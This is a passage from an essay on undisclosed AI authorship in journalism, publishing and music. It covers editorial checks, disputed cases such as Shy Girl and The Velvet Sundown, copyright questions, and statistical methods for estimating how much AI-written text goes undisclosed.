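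The Financial Times's ban is clear, but it may be too broad. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, questions whether it makes sense to forbid people from condensing their own work with AI, when Microsoft Word has long suggested changes to sentences. Condensing a draft with AI differs from accepting Word's suggestions because the model also determines which evidence and qualifications to drop. But an author who compares the two versions can put back anything important.

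The note is more useful than the rule behind it. Readers learned what the model had done and that a longer draft existed, which suggests that the argument was Hausmann's. It was still unclear to them who had written the sentences in that draft and whether he had checked the shortened version.

Gigot's argument works well for one purpose, since readers who wanted to know whether Druckenmiller really thought what the column said got a reliable answer. That mattered because much of the column's news value came from a famous investor publicly rebuking a former colleague.

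An opinion column also makes factual claims, and its writer can sincerely believe a false one that a model supplied. Druckenmiller's column made a sweeping claim about history: "Governments defending prices against fundamentals always lose". He may have learned this from decades of trading, or a model may have suggested it and he may have liked how it sounded. Nobody has shown that the column contained errors, but his sincerity is not evidence that he checked it.

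A contributor's standing is a weaker test. It protects against impostors, because an editor who has known a contributor for years knows that he exists. But Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, points out that novelists have lost book deals over accusations that they used AI, while Druckenmiller got his editor's support. An unknown writer with a good argument could not pass a test based on a long relationship with an editor. Editors may reasonably trust an expert's judgement on bonds more than a stranger's, but that is no reason to tell readers less about how the expert's column was written.

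Gigot also compares AI to the speechwriters and writing firms that politicians and executives employ. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, accepts the comparison but concludes the opposite, that newspapers should disclose both. Tofel, whom Kennedy quotes, thinks disclosure matters less because readers roughly understand how such columns are produced. He still wants editors to know who or what wrote each one and to make sure the person signing stands behind every word.

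Tofel's point is fair for a president or a chief executive, whom few readers think of as a writer, but it is less convincing for a professor, whose readers may well expect the professor to have written the prose. Gigot treats the origin of his own staff's prose as something readers care about. He forbids staff to let AI draft anything because "our readers need to know we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose", as he wrote in a column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). The Journal runs staff and guest columns in the same section without telling readers that different rules on AI apply.

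Even when a column gives a named person's sincere opinion, readers can't tell from that how it was made or which parts anyone checked. A newspaper could address this without banning the use of AI by printing a sentence on what the model did, and it could then still publish Druckenmiller's views.

Bans are also hard to enforce because editors can rarely prove a breach. The New York Times forbids AI in drafting guest essays, and The Washington Post makes guest writers confirm that they used none. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reproduces Semafor's analysis of a month of guest columns in those two papers and The Wall Street Journal. The detector Pangram labelled 10 of 310 columns as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. That fits the finding by Russell and colleagues that opinion pieces in the same papers were 6.4 times as likely as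 news articles to contain AI text.

In November the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert published an essay in the Times about families divided by politics. Pangram rated over 70% of it as probably AI-generated and gave several of his articles elsewhere even higher scores. Alpert told Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, that he had not used AI for any of them and that the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with editors. Without drafts or logs, the Times can't settle the matter fairly. Under a ban, a contributor who admits to using AI loses the column, so those who have used it have a strong reason to deny it.

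### What an editor should check

Some contributors break rules they have never seen. In March 2026 the Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, because the site prohibits AI. She said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, check that her writing made sense, and suggest subheadings and better phrasing. Crikey's editor admitted that nobody had sent her the guidelines before she submitted the article.

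The table sets out five steps in the order an editor would take them, and how each would have worked in the cases above.

| Step | Would have caught or prevented | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the AI rules with the commission, and ask on delivery which tools the writer used and for what | Druckenmiller's drafting, which he admitted when asked; probably Tarnawsky's editing; perhaps Hausmann's condensing | Anyone willing to lie |
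| Confirm identity through contact details found independently, talk to the writer about the article, and match the payment name before publication | The false Caroline Williams; probably Blanchard and the Mississippi columnist | Real people using AI |
| Contact the people interviewed and ask whether the interviews happened | Goldiee; probably Blanchard | The false Williams, whose interviews were real |
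| Compare every quotation with a recording, transcript or original document | The errors by Edwards, Stevis-Gridneff and Vandermeersch | Preston's copied passages, which were not presented as quotations |
| Ask a columnist for the source of each factual claim | False claims that a model supplied, though none is known in Hausmann's or Druckenmiller's column | A model's authorship of accurate prose |

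Sending writers the rules takes little effort and makes a later penalty fairer, but it doesn't stop determined or careless writers from breaking them. The science magazine Undark makes writers tick a box confirming they have read its ban on AI-generated and AI-edited text, but its editor says this "hasn't mattered". The wording can also be too broad to take seriously. The Washington Post's guest writers must confirm that their work was not "created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", which could cover an ordinary spelling checker. A specific question, such as "Did a model write or rewrite any paragraph?", is harder to answer falsely by accident.

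For quotations, the reporter should give the editor a link to the page or the time in the recording. An AI-generated transcript is not enough, because the Times's false quotation looked like one. On a breaking story, an editor who can't find the original in time should cut the quotation rather than paraphrase it, because a paraphrase would still contain an unconfirmed claim.

Identity checks need more care because they can shut out new writers. Nature's features editor, Brendan Maher, dislikes having to mistrust everyone new who approaches him, and says this hurts junior people most. A conversation is a better test than a long list of clips, which a beginner won't have. Undark once insisted on speaking to a writer who had sent an elaborate pitch about US army recruitment in the Vietnam War. She turned out to be a young woman, perhaps a child, who did not know the material in her own pitch.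 A nervous beginner might also do badly on the phone, so the editor should ask about the reporting rather than judge the writer's fluency. Editors should make the same check when a pitch arrives under a familiar name from an unfamiliar address, since the impostor at Science succeeded by using a familiar name.

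## Books, music and other creative work

Complaints about fronting in creative work are mostly about deception because, unlike a news article, a novel or song has no sources to check, and an invented person in a novel is not an error. The audience believed that a person had made the work, and some of them would not have paid for it otherwise. Non-fiction books are an exception, since they can also get facts wrong.

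Coral Hart told The Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and she advises other authors not to disclose their AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Authors accused of using AI for a particular book usually deny it, and the text itself is then often the main evidence.

### The withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Readers accused her of using AI months before Hachette, one of the largest US publishers, announced that it had bought the book. Hachette released it in Britain in November and planned a US edition for April 2026. In January a YouTube critic spent two hours and forty minutes on the novel's repeated phrases and strange similes.

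In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, publishing consultant McIlroy (2026) explains how the story reached The New York Times. He heard about the accusations from an account executive at Pangram, a detection company. He got a digital copy of the book from a friend and sent it to Pangram, which reported that 78.4% of it was AI-generated. Two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, supported that result. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, the Times did its own analysis and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three.

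On 19 March Hachette cancelled the US edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold about 1,800 copies. Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length, but the Times had approached the company only the day before, and SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future* suggests the review took about 24 hours. Ballard told The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the evidence, that the Times first contacted her on the day it published.

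Ballard says she wrote the novel herself and that someone she hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge. She would not give the Times details because she was pursuing legal action, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. The dispute is mainly about who put AI text into the book and how much. If Ballard's account is true, she did not knowingly present AI text as her own. Detector scores can't settle the dispute, because detectors also flag human writing that a model has reworded. A draft from before the edit would be much better evidence than another scan.

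The Drey Dossier also found weaknesses in how the accusers had gathered their evidence. Pangram's chief executive had posted an earlier scan of a copy from a piracy site, with the same 78% result. The account executive who told McIlroy about the book worked in sales. McIlroy told the newsletter he was not certain whether he had tested the self-published edition or Hachette's. None of this makes the score wrong, because a pirated copy normally has the same words, and three detectors are unlikely to agree by chance on a whole novel. But a company that sells detectors had an interest in the story, and Hachette's editors had changed the text between editions. Testing Hachette's own file and Ballard's original would remove the doubt about the copies.

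McIlroy thinks Hachette should have published the novel with a clear advisory and let readers judge. That would have been kinder to Ballard, but for the advisory to be accurate, Hachette would have had to explain who used AI, which was in dispute. Hachette also could have found out earlier. McIlroy compared the two editions and saw that Hachette's editors had copyedited the text, apparently without noticing a problem.

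### How other publishers have responded

Two publishers reached opposite decisions about *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Quebec author Thélyson Orélien. He denies using AI to write it, but has admitted plagiarising passages in a short story and an opinion piece more than a decade ago. His publisher, Éditions du Boréal, confirmed in October that it would keep selling the book, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026). By then the novel had dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over the AI and plagiarism allegations. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use.

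Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that Orélien tried to compile evidence that he wrote the book without AI, but gave up. Giving up is weak evidence against him, because an honest author who kept few drafts would also struggle. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who faces similar allegations over *Wild Horse Country*, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Publishers could make these disputes easier to resolve by asking for such records when they sign a contract.

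A high score for a whole book is more informative than one for a short essay. When The Atlantic reported that a detector had rated H.M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth* 60% AI, the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer called such a result "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human-written book. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), which quotes Iyyer, calls the coverage a witch hunt, and The Atlantic conceded that it had no definitive proof. Iyyer's reasoning is sound if a detector's errors are scattered, since a few stray flags wouldn't add up to 60% of a novel, but less so if an author's style sets off the detector on every page. Even if a model was involved, it may only have polished a draft written by a person.

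### The historian Blake Whiting

In one week in autumn 2025, an author called Blake Whiting published 13 books on archaeology and history through Amazon's self-publishing service. Andrew Lawler, a journalist who has covered many of the same subjects, investigated Whiting in *Who Is Blake Whiting?* (The American Scholar) and found no biography, website or university post. One of the books describes the excavations of an archaeologist who had never heard of Whiting.

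Lawler concludes that Whiting is an invented author and that unknown people used AI to rework other writers' material, including his own magazine features. No one has admitted this. His evidence is the pace of publication, the missing author, the familiar content and the absence of direct quotations, which he thinks was a way to avoid obvious plagiarism. AI is a much more likely explanation than someone stockpiling manuscripts by human hacks and uploading them together. If Lawler is right, the books also misrepresent how they were written. In one introduction, Whiting learns of a discovery "while researching trade networks for an entirely different project".

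The books are apparently quite good. One Amazon reviewer called the volume on Göbekli Tepe, a prehistoric site in Turkey, a "fascinating read". Eric Cline, an archaeologist whose own book covers the same ground, called *1177 BC Revisited* "a complete rip off" but said that it "reads beautifully and is accurate". Cline has the expertise to judge this, but an ordinary reader could not easily check the book, which has no footnotes or bibliography. His verdict on one volume is also weak evidence about the other twelve.

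Amazon says it limits authors to ten new titles a week, which Whiting exceeded. A spokesperson told Lawler that the company removes books that break its guidelines, but declined to comment on Whiting. Amazon keeps the account holder's identity confidential, so Lawler doesn't know whom he could sue. Readers who find a mistake don't know who is responsible either, because the only author name they have is Whiting's.

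### The Velvet Sundown

In June 2025 a band called The Velvet Sundown released two albums of 1970s-style rock on Spotify. Reddit users became suspicious when the songs turned up in their recommended playlists and they could find almost nothing about the musicians. The band had published AI-generated pictures of its supposed members. According to AAA Backstage, the streaming service Deezer added a notice that AI might have created some of the tracks. AAA Backstage also cites a report that most of the band's playlist placements came from four Spotify accounts. That could indicate artificial promotion, but nobody has established who ran the accounts.

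An impostor using the name Andrew Frelon then told Rolling Stone that he spoke for the band, that it had used the music generator Suno and that the project was an "art hoax", according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025). He soon admitted that he had no connection with the band. Blunt reports that he had exploited its absence from social media by making an old account look official. He could fool journalists for a day or so because there was no identifiable musician to contradict him.

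Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* reports that on 3 July the band's real account described it as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", composed and voiced with the support of AI. This confirmed that the four musicians did not exist. How much a person contributed remains unclear, and the claim that the music was made with Suno rests on Frelon, who was lying about his role.

Spotify left the music up, and Far Out's *Band facing AI allegations part of elaborate “art hoax”, spokesperson claims* says the service had no protections against AI music at the time. The project changed its profile to disclose the use of AI, and by September its most popular song had more than three million plays, according to UPM (2025). Listeners who read the profile could then learn that AI was used, but people who heard the songs in a playlist might never have seen the disclosure.

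### What concealment does to copyright

US copyright protects only what a person created. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman explains that the Copyright Office does not treat prompting as authorship, even if the prompts are numerous and complex. Using a model for research, brainstorming or an outline doesn't affect the author's rights, and the author doesn't have to disclose it. But applicants who register a work must identify any AI-generated content in it.

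The US Copyright Office can narrow a registration if the applicant didn't disclose AI-generated material. It registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, then learned from the author's social media posts that an image generator had made the pictures. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the book's text and arrangement but not the individual images.

The leading court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in an image that he said his AI system had made without human involvement, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court affirmed in March 2025. Because Thaler claimed no creative role for himself, the case doesn't settle how much a person must contribute to a work made partly with AI.

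Someone who claims authorship of a work and conceals that an AI wrote it can obtain a copyright registration that looks valid until it is challenged. US authors normally have to register a work before they can sue someone for copying it, but a court can disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. The defendant in such a lawsuit therefore has a strong reason to ask for the author's drafts and chat logs.

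Publishers have a financial reason to care whether a model wrote any of a novel, however good it is. They pay for exclusive rights, but they might not be able to stop competitors from reprinting passages that a model wrote. In 2026, Minotaur, part of Macmillan, cancelled a $2.4 million contract for an unpublished novel by Jerry Valade after detectors raised suspicions. According to the OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), Minotaur could not verify that the manuscript was authentic and worried about the copyright. The copyright worry was reasonable, but it doesn't show that Valade used AI.

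### Noti-Victor's case for disclosure

The law professor Jacob Noti-Victor argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that copyright law encourages creators to conceal their use of AI, even though it penalises them for doing so. Applicants who disclose AI use lose protection for the AI-generated parts, and anyone can look up the disclosure in the public registration. Producers also fear a backlash from audiences. In 2023 the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* volunteered that AI had generated its opening credits. After an outcry, Marvel stressed that AI was only one of the tools its artists used and that nobody had lost a job because of it.

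Noti-Victor identifies two kinds of harm from concealing AI authorship. The first is to consumers who care how a work was made. They may object to AI replacing human labour, value the authenticity of something a person created, or feel attached to an artist whose voice a model has imitated. The second is to art's social role. Noti-Victor sees reading as a kind of dialogue in which people learn about themselves and others, and thinks that hiding AI authorship reduces the work to entertainment. He doesn't think AI authorship is wrong in itself, and he distinguishes between authoring the creative core of a work and assisting with it.

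He thinks a general legal duty to disclose would address the problem more thoroughly than voluntary labels or certificates. But a federal bill proposed in 2023 has made little progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*, so he also proposes narrower measures that use existing law.

Under one proposal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would act where hiding a work's origin materially misleads consumers. The Velvet Sundown would be a fairly easy case because the project made false claims about its fictitious musicians. A novel that doesn't mention AI would be harder, since the FTC would have to show that readers took the omission to mean a person wrote it and that this mattered to them.

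Another measure uses the doctrine of copyright misuse. Someone who claims a whole work as human-made, when a model produced much of it, is claiming material that belongs to the public. If a court finds misuse, the owner can't enforce the copyright even in the parts that a person wrote. This is a serious threat to a film studio or a large publisher, but it would probably not deter whoever is behind Blake Whiting, who can publish 13 books in a week and has little need to defend any one of them in court. For works that imitate a particular artist, Noti-Victor would also use trademark law and the right of publicity, which protects a person's voice and likeness.

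Cooper (2025) argues in *The AI Authorship Distraction* that AI use ranges from negligible to creating entire works, so disclosing it "discloses precisely nothing". That is a good argument against a yes-or-no label, but readers would learn a lot from a statement that a model drafted the chapters from the author's outline. Cooper also objects that nobody can audit AI use in detail, which is harder to answer. In the *Shy Girl* dispute, for example, a regulator would face the same conflicting accounts as Hachette did.

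### If audiences like the work anyway

The strongest objection to Noti-Victor is that a good book is good whoever wrote it. Whiting's readers enjoyed his books, and McIlroy expects readers to eventually accept AI in most new books and care only whether the words "resonate". The law has never required artists to explain their methods. Noti-Victor accepts that consumers' preferences don't automatically deserve legal protection, so he adds the argument about art's social role.

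Experiments can test whether a work's origin affects how people judge it, apart from its quality. In a 2023 study that Noti-Victor cites, Bellaiche and colleagues showed people only AI-made paintings but randomly labelled some of them as human-created. Participants rated those paintings higher on liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, they alone caused the difference.

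A sceptic can say that this result reveals a prejudice, and that an honest label would spoil a painting people would otherwise have enjoyed. Noti-Victor can reply that people value human authorship, so sellers who hide AI use are charging for something they didn't supply. The reply is more convincing for sales, because a seller owes buyers the truth whether or not they can justify their tastes. But ratings in an experiment don't show how many people would skip a song or refuse to buy a book.

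drmeta, in *The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work*, an essay that discloses its own AI assistance, argues that concealment leads people to judge the wrong kind of thing. The novelist Olivie Blake had called *Shy Girl* "audacious" and "inventive". After the accusations, she told the Times that she found the possible use of AI "truly disheartening". The words she had admired were the same, but she had taken them as evidence of another writer's imagination. drmeta concedes that this argument fails for an audience that doesn't care whether a human made the work. The Velvet Sundown may have such an audience, although its play count doesn't distinguish people who knew about the AI from people who let the playlist run.

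## Estimating how much AI work goes undisclosed

The false quotations in Ars Technica and the scans of *Shy Girl* became public because somebody noticed something odd. Counting such cases can't show how common undisclosed AI use is, because the count leaves out everyone who wasn't caught. An estimate needs both the share of works that contain AI text and the share that disclose it. Gray (2025) reports in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that in 2023 readers found a few dozen papers containing leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model", but that count mostly measured how many authors had forgotten to delete them. Gray had earlier estimated from changes in vocabulary that 1.2% to 1.6% of that year's papers showed signs of AI involvement, which would be tens of thousands of papers.

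### Counting marker words

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal", which researchers call marker words. One "delve" proves nothing about one paper, but a sudden rise across a hundred thousand papers needs an explanation. The method has four steps:

1. Choose words that models favour and that could appear in a paper on any topic.
2. Measure how often they appeared each year before models were in wide use. Some researchers stop at 2019, others at ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
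3. Extend that trend to estimate how often the words would appear today if nobody used a model.
4. Attribute the excess to AI and convert it into a share of papers.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give an example with the word "these". From the trend, they expected 33% of biomedical abstracts to contain it in December 2025, but 50% did. Suppose a model put "these" into every abstract it touched. A third of those abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so each 1% of abstracts that a model touched could raise the total by at most 0.67 points. A rise of 17 points therefore requires a model to have touched at least 25% of abstracts:

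minimum AI share = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Counting papers that contain a single word associated with AI writing gives only a minimum for the share that used AI. Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained any word from a larger set, tried sets of different sizes, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum. In simulated data, the result was within two percentage points of the true share. For December 2025, the method put this minimum at 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

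The third step is the weak one, because nobody can observe what authors would have written in 2025 without AI. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, applied a similar calculation to ordinary words such as "galaxy" and "temperature", which models would not be expected to overuse. The calculation should have found no AI use, but it gave an estimate of 51%. The median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The 89% for full biomedical papers may be too high for the same reason. Holzwarth and colleagues also tested random 255-word excerpts, where a paper's length matters much less, and estimated AI use in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods.

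Marker words can also become less common, as "delve" did after researchers publicised it in early 2024. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and found that some declined from 2024 to 2025 while others kept rising. Anyone relying on a fixed list could mistake the declines for a fall in AI use.

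In a variant of the method, researchers have models produce sample texts, compare their word frequencies with those in human writing, and calculate which mix of the two best matches a whole collection. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a population-level method to 1.1 million papers and preprints. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in PNAS in February 2026, uses the same approach. The estimate depends on which models and prompts produced the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that examined the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated AI use at 18% and 35%.

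### Correcting a detector's count

The other method is to run an AI detector over a large sample of works. The share it flags is not the share with AI text, because it misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. Researchers can correct for both:

1. Draw a sample and record the share the detector flags.
2. Measure its false-positive rate on similar texts from before ChatGPT.
3. Measure its sensitivity on texts known to come from models.
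4. Combine the three numbers.

The flagged works are the AI texts that the detector caught plus the human texts it got wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen adjustment:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues, the detector Pangram flagged 9.22% of articles. If its false-positive rate were 1% and its sensitivity 80%, the true share would be (0.0922 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 10.4%. These error rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for those newspapers. The corrected share is higher than the flagged share because, at these rates, missed AI articles outnumber wrongly flagged human ones. With a false-positive rate of 5% and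 the same sensitivity, the estimate would fall to 5.6%.

A small flagged share is much harder to interpret. Pangram flagged about 0.7% of news articles at three leading national papers. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives an estimate slightly below zero, so false positives alone could account for every flag. The finding is informative only if the false-positive rate is well below 0.7%, as outside tests of Pangram on ordinary human prose suggest it is.

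Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, had to correct for false positives when estimating AI use in computer-science papers on arXiv. Among papers from 2020 to 2022, a word-frequency method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. After adjusting for those rates, they estimated AI use in 2025 at 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of the rest. The detector Pangram, which flagged none of the older papers, gave 43.3% and 23.3%, so the two methods still disagreed after the correction.

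Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers seldom know which real authors used a model, which is why Isley and colleagues could not estimate it for their admissions essays. Researchers can test detectors on text they generate themselves, but real authors may use different models or edit the output more heavily. In one outside test, Pangram's sensitivity ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on the model. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the true share for newspapers would be 43% at the lowest sensitivity and 8.8% at the highest. The 43% estimate assumes that all the AI text came from the model Pangram misses most often, but the range shows how heavily the estimate depends on sensitivity, which is mostly guesswork.

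*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million webpages collected between 2019 and August 2026. It combines two detectors and lets their error rates vary by factors such as language. False positive rates can also vary by type of site and length of text. Before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, the uncorrected detector flagged substantially more pages than the corrected estimate. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. About four-fifths of the growth came from sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, that had few links from important sites.

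### Use compared with disclosure

Four studies give figures for both AI use and disclosure. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two, except for newspapers, where Russell and colleagues looked for disclosures only in flagged articles. The 17% for He and Bu is calculated from their published ratio, and the ratio for Gray from Gray's two counts.

| Study | Works and period | Share with AI text | Share disclosing it | Works with AI text for each disclosure |
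|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Journal articles, 2024 | 12% | 0.06% | About 200 |
| He and Bu | Journal articles, first quarter of 2025 | About 17% | 0.43% | About 40 |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy preprints, 2025 | 54% | 0.81% | About 66 |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.22% flagged | 5 of 100 flagged articles | About 20 |

Gray counted articles in the Dimensions database that contained at least two of eight marker words. To set a cautious baseline, Gray assumed that the fastest yearly growth from before 2023 had continued. At that rate, there would have been 848,699 such articles in 2024, but there were 1,580,170. The surplus was about 12% of the year's articles. Articles containing at least two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed no surplus, so a change in how the database indexed papers probably doesn't explain the result.

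The disclosure count is less reliable. A search of another database, Web of Science, found that 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 disclosed AI use, but it would have missed any statement that the database hadn't indexed. Gray also cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which researchers reported not disclosing about half of their AI use. The share was more than three-quarters among PhD students and early-career researchers. The overall figure would mean about two uses for every disclosure, not 200. Respondents may have counted statements that a database search would miss, or they may have been reluctant to admit how rarely they disclose.

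He and Bu estimated AI use mainly from the abstracts of 5.2 million papers in 5,114 journals, then looked for disclosures in the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. They searched for the names of AI tools and for phrases about using them. Many of the results concerned experiments on AI, so they used a model to pick out the passages in which authors described using AI to help with their writing. Only 76 papers, or about 0.1%, contained such a passage.

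In early 2023, only 0.01% of papers disclosed AI use. By the first quarter of 2025, the quarter the 40-to-1 ratio describes, the rate had reached 0.43%. The full-text sample includes only 4,513 papers from 2025, so that rate represents at most about 19 disclosures. Open-access papers were also easier to download, and journals that publish mostly open access had more AI text. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports that Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, praised the use of several methods to check the results and agreed that actual AI use is probably higher.

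He and Bu also found that AI use grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. This is weak evidence that the policies don't work, because the study lacked the dates when journals adopted them, so some papers may predate the policies.

Saad and Ting calibrated their estimate better. Among 207,111 astronomy papers, they found 392 that disclosed using a model, and they measured how often marker words appeared in those compared with papers from before 2020. They also counted marker words in proportion to a paper's length, so that longer papers didn't score higher just for being long. Their estimate for 2025 has a statistical range of 46% to 62%. Other assumptions about how vocabulary would have changed without AI raise it to as much as 80%, and no version they tried went below 36%.

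The main uncertainty is whether authors who disclose AI use write like those who stay silent. If the disclosed papers contain twice as many marker words as the undisclosed ones, the estimate rises by 22 points. The disclosure count is uncertain too. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which their search had found no disclosure and confirmed that it had missed none. As they note, a sample that small only shows that the search misses disclosures in fewer than about 2% of papers. But 2% is more than twice the 0.81% they found. If the true figure were close to that limit, there would be about 19 papers with AI text for each disclosure, not 66. (Saad and Ting disclose that they used Claude Opus 5 to edit their own paper.)

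For the newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues downloaded 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled 5.24% of them AI-generated and 3.98% mixed. Two of the researchers introduced Pangram, so they have an interest in its results looking reliable. As a partial check, the team ran a competing detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero's labels matched 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels.

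The team then read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, each from a different newspaper. Five disclosed AI use, all of them environmental reports such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Choosing one article per newspaper also gives little weight to papers that publish many forecasts with AI disclosures, so the share of all AI-generated articles that disclose AI use may be higher than 5%.

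### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the difference between the estimates of AI use is due to the periods they cover. Saad and Ting estimated AI use in astronomy at 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Their 2024 figure is not far from Gray's 12% for the same year, although the two studies look incompatible in the table.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of full biomedical papers in 2024 involved AI, over four times Gray's figure of 12% for all fields. Some of this gap is due to method. Gray deliberately chose a baseline generous to human authors and did not adjust for AI-assisted papers that would have contained the marker words anyway, so 12% is best read as a minimum. The biomedical figure may be too high because papers have been getting longer. The true share for 2024 probably lies between the two figures.

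Estimated AI use also varies by country. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated it at 37% in papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% in papers from elsewhere, with 28% for the UK and 85% for South Korea. Many authors outside English-speaking countries were probably using AI to translate or polish their writing. None of the three studies of scholarly papers in the table can distinguish such use from having a model write the paper. The newspaper audit separates AI-generated from mixed articles, but a mixed article could be a reporter's draft that a model tidied up or a model's draft that a reporter extended.

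Disclosure rates vary even more than estimates of use, partly because researchers look in different places. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports disclosures in 3.61% of 2025 preprints on the medical server medRxiv, over four times the astronomy rate. According to a model that checked a sample, 79.6% of the disclosures found by the paper's automated search were real, and the search found 82.0% of those that existed. The false positives and missed disclosures nearly cancel out, so the corrected rate is about 3.5%.

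Some disclosures never reach readers because certain journals ask about AI use in the submission system or cover letter, where anyone searching published papers would miss the answers. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, had access to the answers that authors gave the JAMA Network's medical journals, which began asking in 2023. HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review* reports that among 82,829 manuscripts, the share with declared AI use rose from 1.6% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2025. The 2025 share is about ten times the highest rate He and Bu found.

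Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* compares detected AI use with disclosure in manuscripts submitted to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. In 2024, 23% of abstracts contained text that a model had probably generated, and fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, although the publisher required it. These figures come from a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. If disclosure was only a little below a quarter, the ratio of detected to disclosed use would be slightly more than four to one, far lower than in the studies of published papers. Most of these authors still did not disclose their use, but a ratio based only on published text can greatly exaggerate how many authors hid it from the journal.

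### How much of the silence is fronting

At a ratio of 40 to 1, 39 of every 40 papers with AI text didn't disclose it, but some of those papers may not have broken a rule. In January 2025, 1,529 of the journals He and Bu examined had no AI policy that they could identify. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed AI for writing and editing. Gray notes that publishers often exempt copy-editing from disclosure, so authors who used a model only to correct their grammar may have had nothing to declare.

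Disclosures are a poor guide to how other authors used AI, and they don't show that most undisclosed use is harmless, because authors are probably more willing to admit to editing than to having a model draft the text. Gray cites research in which about 80% of disclosures mentioned proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% mentioned generating text. Nearly all the disclosures Saad and Ting read mention grammar, clarity or language editing, and they don't interpret their results as misconduct on a large scale.

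AI text isn't necessarily unchecked or false, either. In the published version of the newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues report that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims. This is a good reason to check AI-generated news more carefully, but the figure is relative, so it doesn't mean that most such articles contain errors. Many of them also contain real reporting. Among flagged articles with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1% had at least one such quotation that Pangram judged to be human-written.

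Work is fronted only if a model substantially produced it. The closest measure of that is the 5.24% of newspaper articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues read 100 of these articles and found no disclosure in 95, so about 5% of American newspaper articles in summer 2025 may have been fronted. This estimate would be too high if Pangram gave the label to drafts that reporters wrote and AI heavily edited, and too low if it missed many articles that a model wrote.

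## Tracing an error back to the model that made it

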